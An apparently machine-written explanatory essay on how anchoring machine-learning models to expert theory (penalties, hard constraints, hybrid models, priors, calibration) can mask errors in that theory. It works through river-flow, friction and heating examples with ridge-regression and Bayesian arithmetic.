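# Can anchoring learned models to expert theory hide where the experts are wrong?

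## What does it mean to anchor a learned model to expert theory?

Anchoring means training a model to agree with expert theory as well as with data. Here, *expert theory* means any theory that people supply, whether it is a physical equation, a set of rules, a model of some process or an expert's stated judgement. A model can be anchored through a penalty for disagreeing with the theory, a fixed structure, a starting point, a training target or any other training choice that pulls it toward the theory. Scientists and engineers do this because they often have little data and often have good theories. But some theories are wrong, and a model that has learned to agree with a wrong theory may give little sign of the error.

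For example, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, set out to predict daily river flow in catchments across Great Britain (a catchment is the land that drains to one point on a river). Their expert theory was a "bucket" model, which treats a catchment as a few stores of water that fill and drain. According to *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023), hydrologists build such models by forming a picture of how the catchment works, formalising it, turning it into mathematics and then writing the program. The later steps therefore all build on the expert's initial picture of the catchment.

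This model has five stores. Precipitation stays in the snow store or moves on, depending on temperature. If the water leaving the snow store exceeds a threshold, the excess goes to a fast store and the rest enters the soil. Some soil water evaporates, and some drains into two slower stores. The fast store and the two slower ones each release water at a rate *s/k*, where *s* is the amount in the store and *k* is a recession parameter (a large *k* means slow draining). River flow is the sum of those releases.

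Eight parameters control the bucket model. A hydrologist would normally fit one fixed set of values to each catchment. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues instead used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. It takes in a year of rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, plus 22 fixed attributes of the catchment, and produces new parameter values for every day. The bucket model then uses those values to calculate a flow. The network can affect the predicted flow only through the buckets, which cannot create water.

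### The loss function and the anchor strength

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, in many small steps so that a single score falls. That score is the loss. Without a theory, the loss measures only how badly the predictions miss the observations. A common way to anchor the network is to add a second term:

total loss = data loss + λ × theory loss

Liu and Chowdhury (2023), in *Deep Learning with Physics Priors as Generalized Regularizers*, write this out for a theory that takes the form of an equation, F = 0:

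$$L = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - G_w(x_j)\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N_p}\sum_{i}\big(F_\theta(G_w(x_i))\big)^2$$

Here G is the network, w its weights, y an observation and θ the theory's coefficients. The first sum runs over data residuals, the differences between prediction and observation. The second runs over equation residuals, the amounts by which the network's output fails to satisfy the prescribed equation. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, is trained to keep the equation residuals small, with or without observations.

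Suppose that in one week 10 mm of rain falls on a catchment, 3 mm evaporates and the stores gain 2 mm. The water balance leaves 5 mm for the river. The network predicts 6 mm, and the gauge records 6.5 mm. The data residual is then −0.5 mm and the equation residual is 1 mm, so with λ = 1 that week adds 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 to the loss. The balance and the gauge disagree by 1.5 mm whatever the network predicts. The rain record may be wrong, groundwater may be arriving from the next valley, or the flow gauge may be faulty, and the loss doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

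The points in the second sum need no measurements. An analyst can evaluate the equation residual at any place or time, so the method helps when data are few. For the same reason, the theory has the most influence where there are no observations to contradict it.

The weight λ, or anchor strength, sets how much agreement with the theory counts relative to agreement with the data. When λ is zero, the theory has no effect. Liu and Chowdhury argue that the right value depends on how wrong the theory is, and that λ should be as large as possible if the theory is exact. Since modellers rarely know how wrong their theory is, they search for λ alongside the weights. For a global map of groundwater, *Reconstruction of Global Groundwater Storage Anomaly from GRACE Satellite Gravimetry* (2026) instead reports short training runs at five weights for a mass-conservation penalty. The team chose 0.5, the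 only value that improved all four of its diagnostics, and gave the most weight to the improvement in how well the model met the constraint itself. This is a reasonable way to make the model follow a constraint, but it cannot test whether the model should follow it.

### Five forms of anchoring

**A penalty** is the form just described. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Short-Term Flood Prediction* (Gebre, Talreja and Hashemi-Beni, 2026) penalised an LSTM whenever rain fell and its predicted flow was lower three days later. This penalty had a weight of 0.1, and a second penalty on abrupt daily changes had a weight of 0.01. The rain rule is sensible but sometimes false, because a river receding after a flood will keep falling through a drizzle. The constraint is soft, so the model can still learn to break the rule if enough data contradict it.

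**A hard constraint** forces the model to obey the theory whatever the data show. *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* (2021) describes a network for daily river discharge whose architecture conserves mass. In a network of this type, the memory cells hold quantities of water, and each step can only move water between cells or release it. There is no λ to tune, and no amount of contrary data can make the network violate conservation of mass. Wikle, North and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistician's Overview of Mechanistic-Informed Modeling*, trace the distinction between hard and soft constraints to weather forecasting in the decades after 1950, where a "strong" constraint forced the solution to follow the physical model exactly and a "weak" one allowed for error in the model.

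**A learned correction** can also be added to a theory's prediction. A network predicts how far off the theory will be, and the forecast is the sum of the two predictions. *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (Adombi, 2025) cites work by Konapala and colleagues in which an LSTM learned to predict the errors of a process-based river model from five weather variables. The correction improved accuracy across a wide range of catchments, with the largest gains where the process-based model had done badly.

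**A network that sets the theory's parameters** is the British river case. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) puts the design in two lines:

θ = LSTM(x, A)

q = HBV(θ, x)

The network takes in weather *x* and catchment attributes *A* and returns parameters θ, which HBV, a widely used bucket model, uses to compute flow *q*. Hydrologists score such models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a median NSE of 0.732 on 671 American basins with HBV as the backbone, compared with 0.748 for an LSTM without a bucket model.

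Models that combine a theory-based part with a learned part are called hybrid or gray-box models. Examples include a theory with a learned correction and a theory with parameters set by a neural network.

**A network that starts from expert rules** has the theory in its initial weights. Suppose forecasters believe that a river floods when the soil is saturated and heavy rain is falling. A programmer can write this rule into one unit of a network by giving each condition a weight of 4 and the unit a threshold of 6. The unit then switches on only when both conditions hold, because together they contribute 8 and either alone contributes 4. Training on examples then changes the weights, and some early programs corrected expert rules this way. Unless the loss also penalizes departures from the rule, how closely the network keeps to it depends on how large the initial weights are and how long training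 lasts.

Some cases fit none of these neatly. For example, the survey *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) describes adding simulation results to the training data, so that the network learns from a theory's output as if it were observed data.

### Why people anchor

Researchers usually anchor a model to theory because data are scarce, and the evidence that it helps is uneven. Gebre and colleagues trained on 78 samples from one American river and saw NSE rise from 0.20 to 0.23 when they added their penalties. With the full record, it rose only from 0.244 to 0.256. Both gains are small, and the forecasts were still poor. Liu and Chowdhury got much larger gains on simulated problems. In one, a pattern travels along a line at constant speed, and the network is given only a few points of it. They supplied a speed of 25 in one run and 35 in another, although they later fitted the speed and got a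 value near 30. Both wrong values cut the test error to about a sixth of the error without regularisation.

A wrong theory can improve predictions when the alternative is a network trained on too little data, so better accuracy after anchoring is poor evidence that the theory is right.

A related reason to use theory is that it can stop a flexible network from fitting measurement error. Modellers also hope that theory will help a model predict accurately outside the conditions in its training data. When Gebre and colleagues doubled the rainfall in their inputs, the anchored network predicted a steady rise in flow, while the ordinary LSTM's predictions levelled off and fluctuated. But nobody has observed that river under doubled rainfall, so the test shows that the network followed the rule, not whether its predictions were accurate. On extreme events, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities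 of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) reports that hybrids performed about as well as LSTMs, although the argument for extrapolation suggests they should have done better.

Another reason to anchor a model to theory is interpretability. A bucket model estimates soil moisture even if nobody trained it on soil moisture, and an engineer can inspect that estimate. In *Physics-informed machine learning*, a thesis in partnership with the French electricity company EDF, Doumèche (2025) gives explainability as one of the company's reasons for building human knowledge into its forecasts. That knowledge can be quite loose; one of his examples is that demand for electricity falls when the price rises, other things being equal.

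### Four ways a theory can be wrong

A theory is misspecified when, as stated, it cannot match the real system because a coefficient, a mechanism or its structure is wrong. Discrepancy is the difference between what the theory predicts at its true parameter values and what the real system does. Computing residuals takes only a trained model and some data, but computing the discrepancy directly would require the true parameter values and the true behaviour of the system, which nobody knows.

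The simplest fault is a wrong coefficient. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, note that coefficients often come from a configuration file, an upstream simulation or a collaborator, and list misconfiguration, mismatched units and outdated values as sources of error. If this is the only fault, the theory works once the coefficient is corrected, so the discrepancy is zero.

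If a theory leaves out a mechanism, no parameter value can make up for it. Bucket models of natural catchments, for example, generally have no term for a dam operator holding water back or a town pumping it out. Where either happens, the predicted flow will be off even with the true soil capacity and recession rates.

A theory can also include the relevant processes but arrange them wrongly. Fock (2026), in *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, studies a sensor that picks up several diffusion processes with different rates, while the model assumes a single rate. This kind of error is not sharply distinct from a missing mechanism. For real catchments, the right structure is often unclear. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) compares traditional bucket arrangements with more flexible networks of the same mass-conserving units. The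 two approaches led to the same architecture in only 173 of 513 catchments.

River modellers had a strong hint that their theories lacked something, because LSTMs without any theory kept outperforming their models on the same weather data. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, used that gap as a measure of what the inputs contained, then refined a bucket-type model one observed deficit at a time. The resulting model has no daily neural network. It reached a median NSE of 0.863 on British catchments, where two LSTMs scored 0.869 and 0.862, and 0.765 on American ones, where they scored 0.751 and 0.754. An LSTM used this way is an unanchored comparison model. It learns from the same data without the theory, so the comparison shows how much the theory improves or worsens predictions.

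Finally, a correct law can be applied to badly measured quantities. Water is conserved, but a rain gauge's record can differ from the amount that fell. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports that enforcing conservation appears to reduce the overall skill of river models, because networks without that constraint learn to compensate for biases in the data. This effect explains only a small part of the LSTM's lead over traditional models. The fault lies in the measurements, so this is not strictly misspecification, but it can look the same in the residuals.

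### Three kinds of concealment

Any of these faults can hide behind a model that appears to work. A penalty can pull predictions toward the theory and away from observations that contradict it. McShannon and Dietrich note that a low training loss is no reassurance when the loss uses the faulty equation as its standard. Adjustable parameters can absorb the error by settling at values that fit the data but no longer measure the physical quantity they are named after, as happened with the diffusion rate in Fock's experiments. In a hybrid, the learned part can correct the theory without revealing that it was wrong. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) found that LSTMs drove bucket parameters to values that effectively cancelled the storage the experts had prescribed.

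## How can a penalty make contrary evidence disappear?

A model with one adjustable number is enough to show the effect. Suppose that for 101 weeks a hydrologist records the surplus of rain over evaporation in a catchment (*x*, in centimetres) and the flow in its river (*y*, also in centimetres). The model is *y* = θ*x* + noise. The expert theory is θ₀ = 1.0, meaning that all of the surplus reaches the river. To anchor the model, the hydrologist picks the θ that minimises

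$$\sum (y-\theta x)^2 + \lambda(\theta-\theta_0)^2$$

Statisticians call this ridge regression. In the textbook version θ₀ is zero, but the method works the same way with any reference value.

Write S for Σx² and θ̂ for the unanchored estimate, the value that minimises the first sum alone. The first sum equals its own minimum plus S(θ − θ̂)², so the hydrologist is in effect minimising S(θ − θ̂)² + λ(θ − θ₀)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

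$$\theta_\lambda = \frac{S\hat\theta + \lambda\theta_0}{S+\lambda}$$

The anchored estimate is a weighted average of what the data suggest and what the theory predicts, with weights S and λ.

Suppose S = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the unanchored estimate is 0.8. About a fifth of the surplus never reaches the gauge, perhaps because it drains underground into the next valley. The standard error of θ̂ is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the gap of 0.2 between data and theory is four standard errors. If the theory were right, a gap that large would occur about once in 16,000 datasets.

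With λ = 400, the estimate becomes (80 + 400)/500 = 0.96. The visible gap is now 0.04, less than one standard error, so someone who saw only the fitted model would probably take it as support for the theory.

| λ | Estimate | Visible gap, in standard errors of θ̂ | Sum of squared data residuals | Likelihood-ratio statistic against θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 3.2 | 25.2 | 0.6 |
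| 100 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 27.6 | 10.2 |
| Hard constraint | 1.00 | 0 | 29.0 | 16.0 |

The sum of squared errors rises only from about 25 to 27.6, and the typical miss from 0.50 cm to 0.52 cm. Chance alone would move the sum by about 3.5 from one set of 101 weeks to another, so a rise of 2.6 looks like noise rather than a sign of the problem.

The rise in squared error isn't noise, because both fits use the same 101 weeks and most of the noise cancels when one compares them. The likelihood-ratio statistic makes this comparison by doubling the difference in log-likelihood between the fits. Here it equals the rise in squared error divided by the noise variance, which is 2.56/0.25, or about 10.2. If the true slope were 0.96, a value that large would occur about once in 700 datasets.

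The evidence is therefore still in the data. The anchored model overpredicts flow by about 0.16 cm for every centimetre of surplus, so a plot of data residuals against *x* would slope slightly downward. Anyone who knows S and λ can also recover the full 0.2 by multiplying the visible gap by (S + λ)/S, which is 5 here. A neural network with thousands of weights has no single S to use in this correction. Modellers can instead train an unanchored model for comparison, but many have no reason to do so if the anchored one seems to fit.

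### The theory as a prior

The same estimate can be derived with Bayesian statistics, which combines a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, stated before seeing the data (the prior), with the data to get an updated distribution (the posterior). *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) points out that a ridge penalty centred on θ₀ corresponds to a normal prior centred on θ₀, and that the anchored estimate is the posterior mean. The prior's variance is the noise variance divided by λ.

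Choosing λ therefore means choosing how confident to be in the theory. With λ = 400, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so the hydrologist has in effect declared 95% confidence that the slope lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Few people who set a penalty weight think of it this way. The unanchored estimate of 0.8 is eight prior standard deviations from the theory's value of 1, which is strong reason to doubt either the prior or the data.

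The posterior does not show this. It has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of about 0.022, so its 95% interval runs from 0.92 to just over 1.00. That interval includes the theory's value but excludes the data's estimate by a wide margin. It is also narrower than an interval from the theory or the data alone.

Walter and Augustin (2009) show in *Bayesian Linear Regression* that when the noise level is known, the posterior variance depends on the amount of data and the strength of the prior, but not on how far the data are from the prior. So the standard deviation would still have been 0.022 if the data had agreed with the theory perfectly.

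They give a starker example with categories. An expert puts the probability of an outcome at 0.25, with confidence equivalent to five observations. The next ten observations all show that outcome. The posterior estimate moves to 0.75, and its variance falls from 1/32 to 3/256, so the analysis becomes more certain even though the data strongly contradict the expert.

If the model must also estimate the noise level, a large gap between prior and data raises the estimated noise, which widens the posterior. In the river example, with almost no prior information about the noise, the estimated variance would rise from 0.25 to about 0.28 and the posterior would widen by about 6%. Walter and Augustin note that in a model with many coefficients, a conflict over one of them widens the uncertainty on all of them, so the reader can't tell which part of the theory conflicts with the data.

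Much of the problem comes from the shape of the normal distribution. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) describes how, when a normal prior and normal data disagree, the posterior settles on values in between that neither source supports. The tails of a normal curve fall so fast that the values favored by one source are nearly impossible under the other, so the posterior concentrates between them. A prior with heavier tails loses its influence when the conflict is large.

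Suppose the hydrologist replaces the normal prior with a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale. The most probable slope drops from 0.96 to 0.90, and the visible gap grows to two standard errors. If the data had given a slope of 0.5, the estimate would have been 0.90 with the normal prior and about 0.53 with the Student prior.

This has limits. Gagnon assumes that the data are trustworthy and should therefore override the theory when the two conflict, but a faulty flow gauge would break that assumption. He also finds that a Student prior doesn't resolve the conflict when the expert is so overconfident that the prior is far too narrow. For that case he proposes a prior whose tails never fall below a constant level. Separate tests for conflict between prior and data also exist, but a modeller has to decide to run them.

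### What more data does

One might expect the problem to go away as data accumulate. Whether it does depends on how the modeller writes the loss.

Suppose the hydrologist collects ten times as much data, so that S = 1000, and leaves λ at 400. The estimate becomes (800 + 400)/1400, or about 0.857. With S = 10,000 it is about 0.81, as the data gradually outweigh the theory.

But many physics-informed losses don't work like that. In Liu and Chowdhury's loss, for example, both terms are averages and λ is constant. Averaging the data term in the river example gives

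$$\frac{1}{n}\sum (y-\theta x)^2 + c\,(\theta-\theta_0)^2$$

Multiplying through by *n* doesn't change where the minimum lies and gives the original problem with λ = *cn*, so the anchor strength grows in proportion to the number of observations. With *c* near 4, λ is 400 at 101 observations and 4000 at ten times as many. The estimate is 0.96 in both cases, and it will still be 0.96 with a million observations.

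*A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) derives this for regressions with any fixed number of coefficients. If λ becomes negligible relative to *n* and the theory's error isn't growing, the anchored estimate eventually behaves like ordinary least squares. If λ/*n* settles at a positive value, the bias remains. If the theory's error is also fixed, the bias grows without limit relative to the standard errors, which keep shrinking. In the river example, the anchored and unanchored estimates differ by 0.16, which is 3.2 standard errors at S = 100 and about 10 at S = 1000.

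This helps a careful reader a little. At S = 1000 the visible gap of 0.04 is about 2.5 standard errors, so someone who checks the fitted slope against the theory may now notice it, but only if the model has a slope to check. If the model is a neural network and the reader looks only at its average squared error, that error stays near 0.27 however much data arrives, and nobody knows in advance that it should have been 0.25.

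In theory, the remedy is to reduce the penalty's weight as data accumulate. *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) proves error bounds for models with a penalty based on a linear differential equation. The loss averages the data term, and the theorem requires the penalty's weight to tend to zero as the number of observations, *n*, grows. In the one case the paper solves completely, the equation holds the quantity constant. If that equation is wrong, the weight is proportional to *n*^(−2/3) divided by the size of the equation's error, so going from 100 observations to 10,000 would cut the weight by a factor of about 22. If the equation is exactly right, the weight can shrink far more slowly, as 1/log *n*.

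They also ran a small simulation with between 10 and 10,000 observations. In one version the true function was constant, and in the other it varied slightly, by a tenth of the distance from the centre. The prediction error fell roughly as n^(−1.02) in the first and n^(−0.77) in the second. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error by a factor of about 110 when the theory is right and about 35 when it is slightly wrong. So if the modeller sets the weight well, a good theory improves predictions and a poor one does limited harm. But the formula for the weight includes the theory's error, which is unknown.

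### When a wrong theory still helps

None of this means that anchoring is a mistake. Write *w* = λ/(S + λ) for the share of the anchored estimate that comes from the theory, *s* for the standard error of the unanchored estimate, and δ for the theory's true error. The expected squared error of the anchored estimate is

$$(1-w)^2 s^2 + w^2\delta^2$$

The first part is variance, the error that comes from noise in the data, and anchoring reduces it. The second part is squared bias, and anchoring increases it. The unanchored estimate has an expected squared error of *s*², so anchoring helps whenever

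$$\delta < s\sqrt{\frac{2-w}{w}}$$

In the river example, *w* = 0.8, and the limit is √1.5, or about 1.22 standard errors. Anchoring therefore reduces the expected squared error if the true slope is within about 0.06 of the theory's value. If the theory is exactly right, anchoring cuts it to 1/25 of its unanchored value. If the theory is off by one standard error, anchoring still cuts it by about a third. If the theory is off by 0.2, as the data suggest, anchoring makes it about ten times larger.

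The limit in this condition approaches one standard error as *w* approaches 1, so even a hard constraint to a wrong value gives a lower expected squared error than the data alone if the value is within one standard error of the truth. As *w* approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, so any theory, however bad, improves the estimate if its weight is small enough. Iwasawa (2025), in *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation*, derives approximate versions of both results for a broad class of nonlinear models. But the gain from a bad theory can be small. In the river example, with an error of 0.2, the best λ is 6.25, and it reduces the expected squared error by about 6%.

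The limit is measured in standard errors, which shrink with more data, so a theory can be accurate enough for a small dataset but not for a larger one. If the true slope is 0.95 and the modeller keeps *w* at 0.8, anchoring helps until S reaches about 150 and does harm after that. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* (2025) reaches a comparable result for penalties based on differential equations. Such a penalty improves on plain fitting only when the excess equation residual at the target function is below a level of order 1/*n*.

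The same trade-off appears in physics-informed networks. According to *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (2026), raising λ always lowers the variance of the predictions, while a wrong equation adds a bias. *Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning* (2026) tested this on a simulated crystalliser with a deliberately wrong model of solubility (how much of a substance will dissolve). A moderate weight on the wrong physics could still reduce the variance, but with a large weight the two losses competed and the predictions got worse.

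Letting the data set the weight can limit the damage. *Restricted nonlinear shrinkage of high-dimensional residual covariance matrices in multivariate regressions* (2026) compares two ways of using a restriction that may be false. Imposing it outright helps when the restriction holds, but causes a loss that grows with the square of the violation when it doesn't. A Stein-type estimator instead uses the data to set how far it shrinks toward the restriction. However badly the restriction fails, this estimator does worse than ignoring the restriction by at most an amount of order 1/*n*.

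That protects the accuracy of the estimate, but it doesn't make the disagreement visible. The factor 1 − *w* both reduces the effect of noise and shrinks the gap between model and theory. A modeller can't get the first effect without the second, even when anchoring is the right choice for prediction.

### Choosing λ by cross-validation

Modellers usually choose λ by cross-validation, because training error is always lowest at λ = 0. They split the data into parts, train on all but one, and measure the error on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and each candidate λ, then choose the λ with the lowest average error.

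In the river example, leave-one-week-out cross-validation works well. It would choose a λ of roughly 7 and give an estimate of about 0.81, so nearly all of the gap would be visible again. A penalty of 400 must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as a default setting or a wish to see the constraint satisfied.

*A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* offers an alternative that makes the modeller's assumption explicit. One states the largest error the theory could plausibly have and chooses λ to minimise the worst-case prediction error. For a single slope, this gives

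$$\lambda = \frac{\text{noise variance}}{(\text{largest plausible error})^2}$$

An expert who thinks the slope could be off by 0.2 should set λ to 6.25. Setting it to 400 means claiming that the slope can't be off by more than 0.025. If the expert won't name any limit, the rule gives λ = 0. The data can't fully determine λ, because when the theory's error is about the size of the standard error, no amount of data gives a reliable estimate of the ratio between them.

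Cross-validation is less dependable in larger models. Liu and Chowdhury tuned λ for a simulated chemical reaction whose true rate coefficient was 10, using 50 noisy observations along with the starting and boundary values. When they supplied a coefficient of 15, their search settled on λ = 0.045 and the test error was 0.0023. When they supplied 5, it settled on λ = 0.90, twenty times as high, and the test error was 0.0067. That error was lower than the 0.0187 they got with no regularisation, but higher than the 0.0036 they got from weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that uses no physics. So a large tuned λ is poor evidence that a theory is sound.

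The test error also varied erratically with λ. With the coefficient of 5, it was 0.0077 at λ = 0.00001, 0.0164 at 0.001, 0.0064 at 0.01 and 0.0117 at 0.1. A weight of 0.00001 should have almost no effect, so chance in training probably explains part of these differences and may also have influenced which λ was chosen.

Data that are correlated over time, such as river flow, are another difficulty. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* notes that it isn't clear what cross-validation guarantees for such data.

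Iwasawa found a case where cross-validation anchors too weakly. He simulated choices among three options, one of which was chosen only about 16 times per dataset, and pulled the coefficients toward a moderately wrong target. With 100 observations, ordinary estimation produced wildly wrong coefficients in 127 of 5,000 runs. Cross-validation reduced that number only to 122, while a rule based directly on the error in the coefficients reduced it to 29. Cross-validation did poorly because it selects the penalty that gives the best average prediction, and rare outcomes have little effect on an average.

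Cross-validation can miss a faulty theory because it averages error over the whole validation set. Suppose a flood theory is accurate on ordinary days but badly wrong during floods, and the validation set has 990 ordinary days and 10 flood days. Anchoring lowers the mean squared error on ordinary days from 0.30 to 0.27 and raises it on flood days from 0.5 to 2.5. The overall average falls from 0.302 to 0.292, so cross-validation picks the anchored model, even though its error is five times as large on the days that matter most. If the validation set contains no floods, the comparison is 0.30 against 0.27, and the data contain no evidence of the problem.

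The same λ also pulls the model harder toward the theory where there is less data. Suppose the model has one coefficient for ordinary days, with S = 100, and another for floods, with S = 1. A λ of 25 gives the theory a share of 20% in the first and 96% in the second. If the theory's flood coefficient is off by 2.0, which is four standard errors even with so little data, the fitted coefficient will differ from the theory's by only about 0.08. Experts have also had fewer chances to notice their mistakes in rare conditions.

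Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, studied how the best penalty changes when conditions differ from those in the training data. They analysed penalties that pull toward zero, but the same arithmetic applies to penalties that pull toward a theory, once one subtracts the theory's predictions from the data. The best λ is typically smaller than the one that suits the training conditions, and it can be negative. A negative λ pushes the estimate away from the theory. With λ = −20, the river model's slope would be 0.75, lower than the 0.8 estimated from the data alone. The lower slope would be better if the underground leak got worse in wet years, but a hydrologist with validation data only from ordinary years could not find that out.

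## Can adjusting a theory's parameters conceal a missing mechanism?

A penalty keeps a theory's parameters close to the expert's values, while calibration keeps the form of the theory and fits its parameters to data. If the theory leaves out a mechanism, calibration can change only the parameters, so it moves them to whatever values best make up for the omission. Calibration can seem safer because nothing pulls the parameters toward anyone's guess, but that doesn't prevent this problem.

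O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, demonstrates this with an imaginary machine that turns effort (*x*) into work (*y*). The expert theory is *y* = β*x*, where β is the rate at which the machine converts effort into work, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine also loses work to friction, and loses a larger share at higher effort:

$$y = \frac{0.65x}{1+0.05x}$$

The theory has no term for friction. With the true β, it predicts 2.60 units of work at *x* = 4, but the machine delivers 2.17, a discrepancy of −0.43.

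A modeller who doesn't know β would measure the work at several levels of effort and fit a straight line through the origin. O'Hagan did this with noisy simulated measurements over three ranges of effort. The table gives his estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets.

| Observations | *x* from 0.1 to 2 | *x* from 0.1 to 4 | *x* from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
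| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the true value of β is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. With unlimited data, the modeller would be certain that β is 0.565. The table's estimate of 0.656 is nearly right only by luck, because more data from the same range lower it toward 0.605.

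The value 0.565 is the machine's typical efficiency for efforts up to *x* = 4, friction included, and the modeller has labelled it β. A least-squares slope is an average of *y*/*x* that gives the most weight to high efforts, and in the real machine *y*/*x* falls from 0.65 near zero effort to 0.54 at *x* = 4.

The fitted line also stays close to the true curve. With β at 0.565, it is off by at most 0.09 up to *x* = 4, compared with 0.43 for the theory with its true parameter. At *x* = 4, adjusting the parameter therefore hides nearly four fifths of the discrepancy. O'Hagan's standard deviations imply measurement noise of about 0.25, so a plot of the data residuals would show little of what remains.

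### Estimates that depend on where one looks

Comparing the table's columns can suggest that *y* = β*x* is wrong. If it were right, every range would give the same β apart from noise. With 91 observations, low efforts give 0.611 and high efforts 0.528, a difference of almost four standard errors. With 11 observations, the estimates are 0.549 and 0.533, which are too close to suggest a problem. The comparison therefore helps only if each range has enough data and someone thinks to make it.

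The shift is larger in O'Hagan's other example, an object in a hot medium that warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The theory gives its temperature at time *t* as θ₁*t* exp(−θ₂*t*), where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling. The simulated true temperature is 10*t*(1 + *t*²/10)^(−1.5), which doesn't fall exponentially. O'Hagan fitted the theory to 91 observations from each of three periods.

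| Period observed | Heating rate θ₁ | Time of peak | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 (0.11) | 5.00 (0.47) | 19.42 (1.55) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 (0.13) | 3.61 (0.13) | 14.75 (0.38) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 (0.19) | 2.52 (0.04) | 11.85 (0.08) |
| True value | 10 | 2.24 | 12.17 |

As the period gets longer, the predicted peak becomes more accurate but the estimated heating rate becomes less accurate. The longest period includes the peak, so the fitted curve has to bend in roughly the right place, and the fit shifts θ₁ to compensate for the error. The heating rates estimated from the shortest and longest periods differ by about ten standard errors, which is very strong evidence against the theory. But a modeller with data only from the shortest period would have no second estimate to compare, and would predict a peak far too high and far too late.

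Such a shift shows that the theory fails with constant parameters, but not why. *Nonparametric Functional Calibration of Computer Models* (2016) points out that a model may seem to lack a mechanism when its parameter actually varies with conditions. In its example, a material's resistance to plastic deformation changes with temperature. The theory therefore needs a parameter that depends on temperature, and a general correction to the theory's output would hide this dependence.

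Someone who trusts the theory can also mistake the shift in its parameters for a discovery. In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) simulated a common laboratory experiment in which biologists scrape a strip out of a layer of cells and watch the gap refill. The simulated cells divided at a rate of 1 per day at low density and spread into the gap. In the theory they fitted, growth slows with crowding, but there is no spatial element. They fitted it to two experiments with strips of different widths.

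With five measurements at each time point, the estimated growth rates of the two populations were 0.67 and 0.89. With 200 measurements, they were 0.693 (95% interval 0.689 to 0.697) and 0.913 (0.909 to 0.918). A biologist could reasonably conclude that the populations grow at different rates, even though the cells were identical. In a simpler test without a spatial element, a wrong growth law fitted so well that Browning and colleagues think the error would probably go unnoticed in data from a single starting density.

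### Adding a term for the theory's error

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a remedy in 2001, which is to include the theory's error in the model:

observation = theory(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + noise

Here δ is the discrepancy, a function of unknown shape. They gave it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. The curves are usually centred on zero, so the modeller expects the theory to be roughly right but allows for error in either direction. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that without δ, calibration pushes the theory to fit the data even when the theory's structure is wrong.

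The term creates a new problem, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the modeller has unlimited data and knows the real system's behaviour, *r*(*x*), exactly over the observed range. Pick any θ at all and define

$$\delta_\theta(x) = r(x) - \text{theory}(x,\theta)$$

The theory plus δ_θ now equals *r*(*x*) everywhere. Since this works for every θ, every θ fits perfectly and the data cannot favour one over another. In Bayesian terms,

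$$p(\theta \mid r) \propto p(\theta)\; p_\delta\big(r - \text{theory}(\cdot,\theta)\big)$$

where *p*(θ) is the prior for the parameter and *p*_δ is the prior for the discrepancy. The data fix the total, and the priors decide how to divide it.

In the machine example, β = 0.65 requires a δ that falls steadily to −0.43 at *x* = 4, whereas β = 0.565 requires one that stays between −0.09 and 0.06. A prior that puts most of its weight on small errors around zero will tend to favour 0.565, even if the modeller has measured the machine perfectly. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) says that the prior on δ may keep influencing the parameter estimate however much data arrives. The argument doesn't require δ to be a Gaussian process, so it also applies to the neural networks that represent δ in some PINNs and hybrid models.

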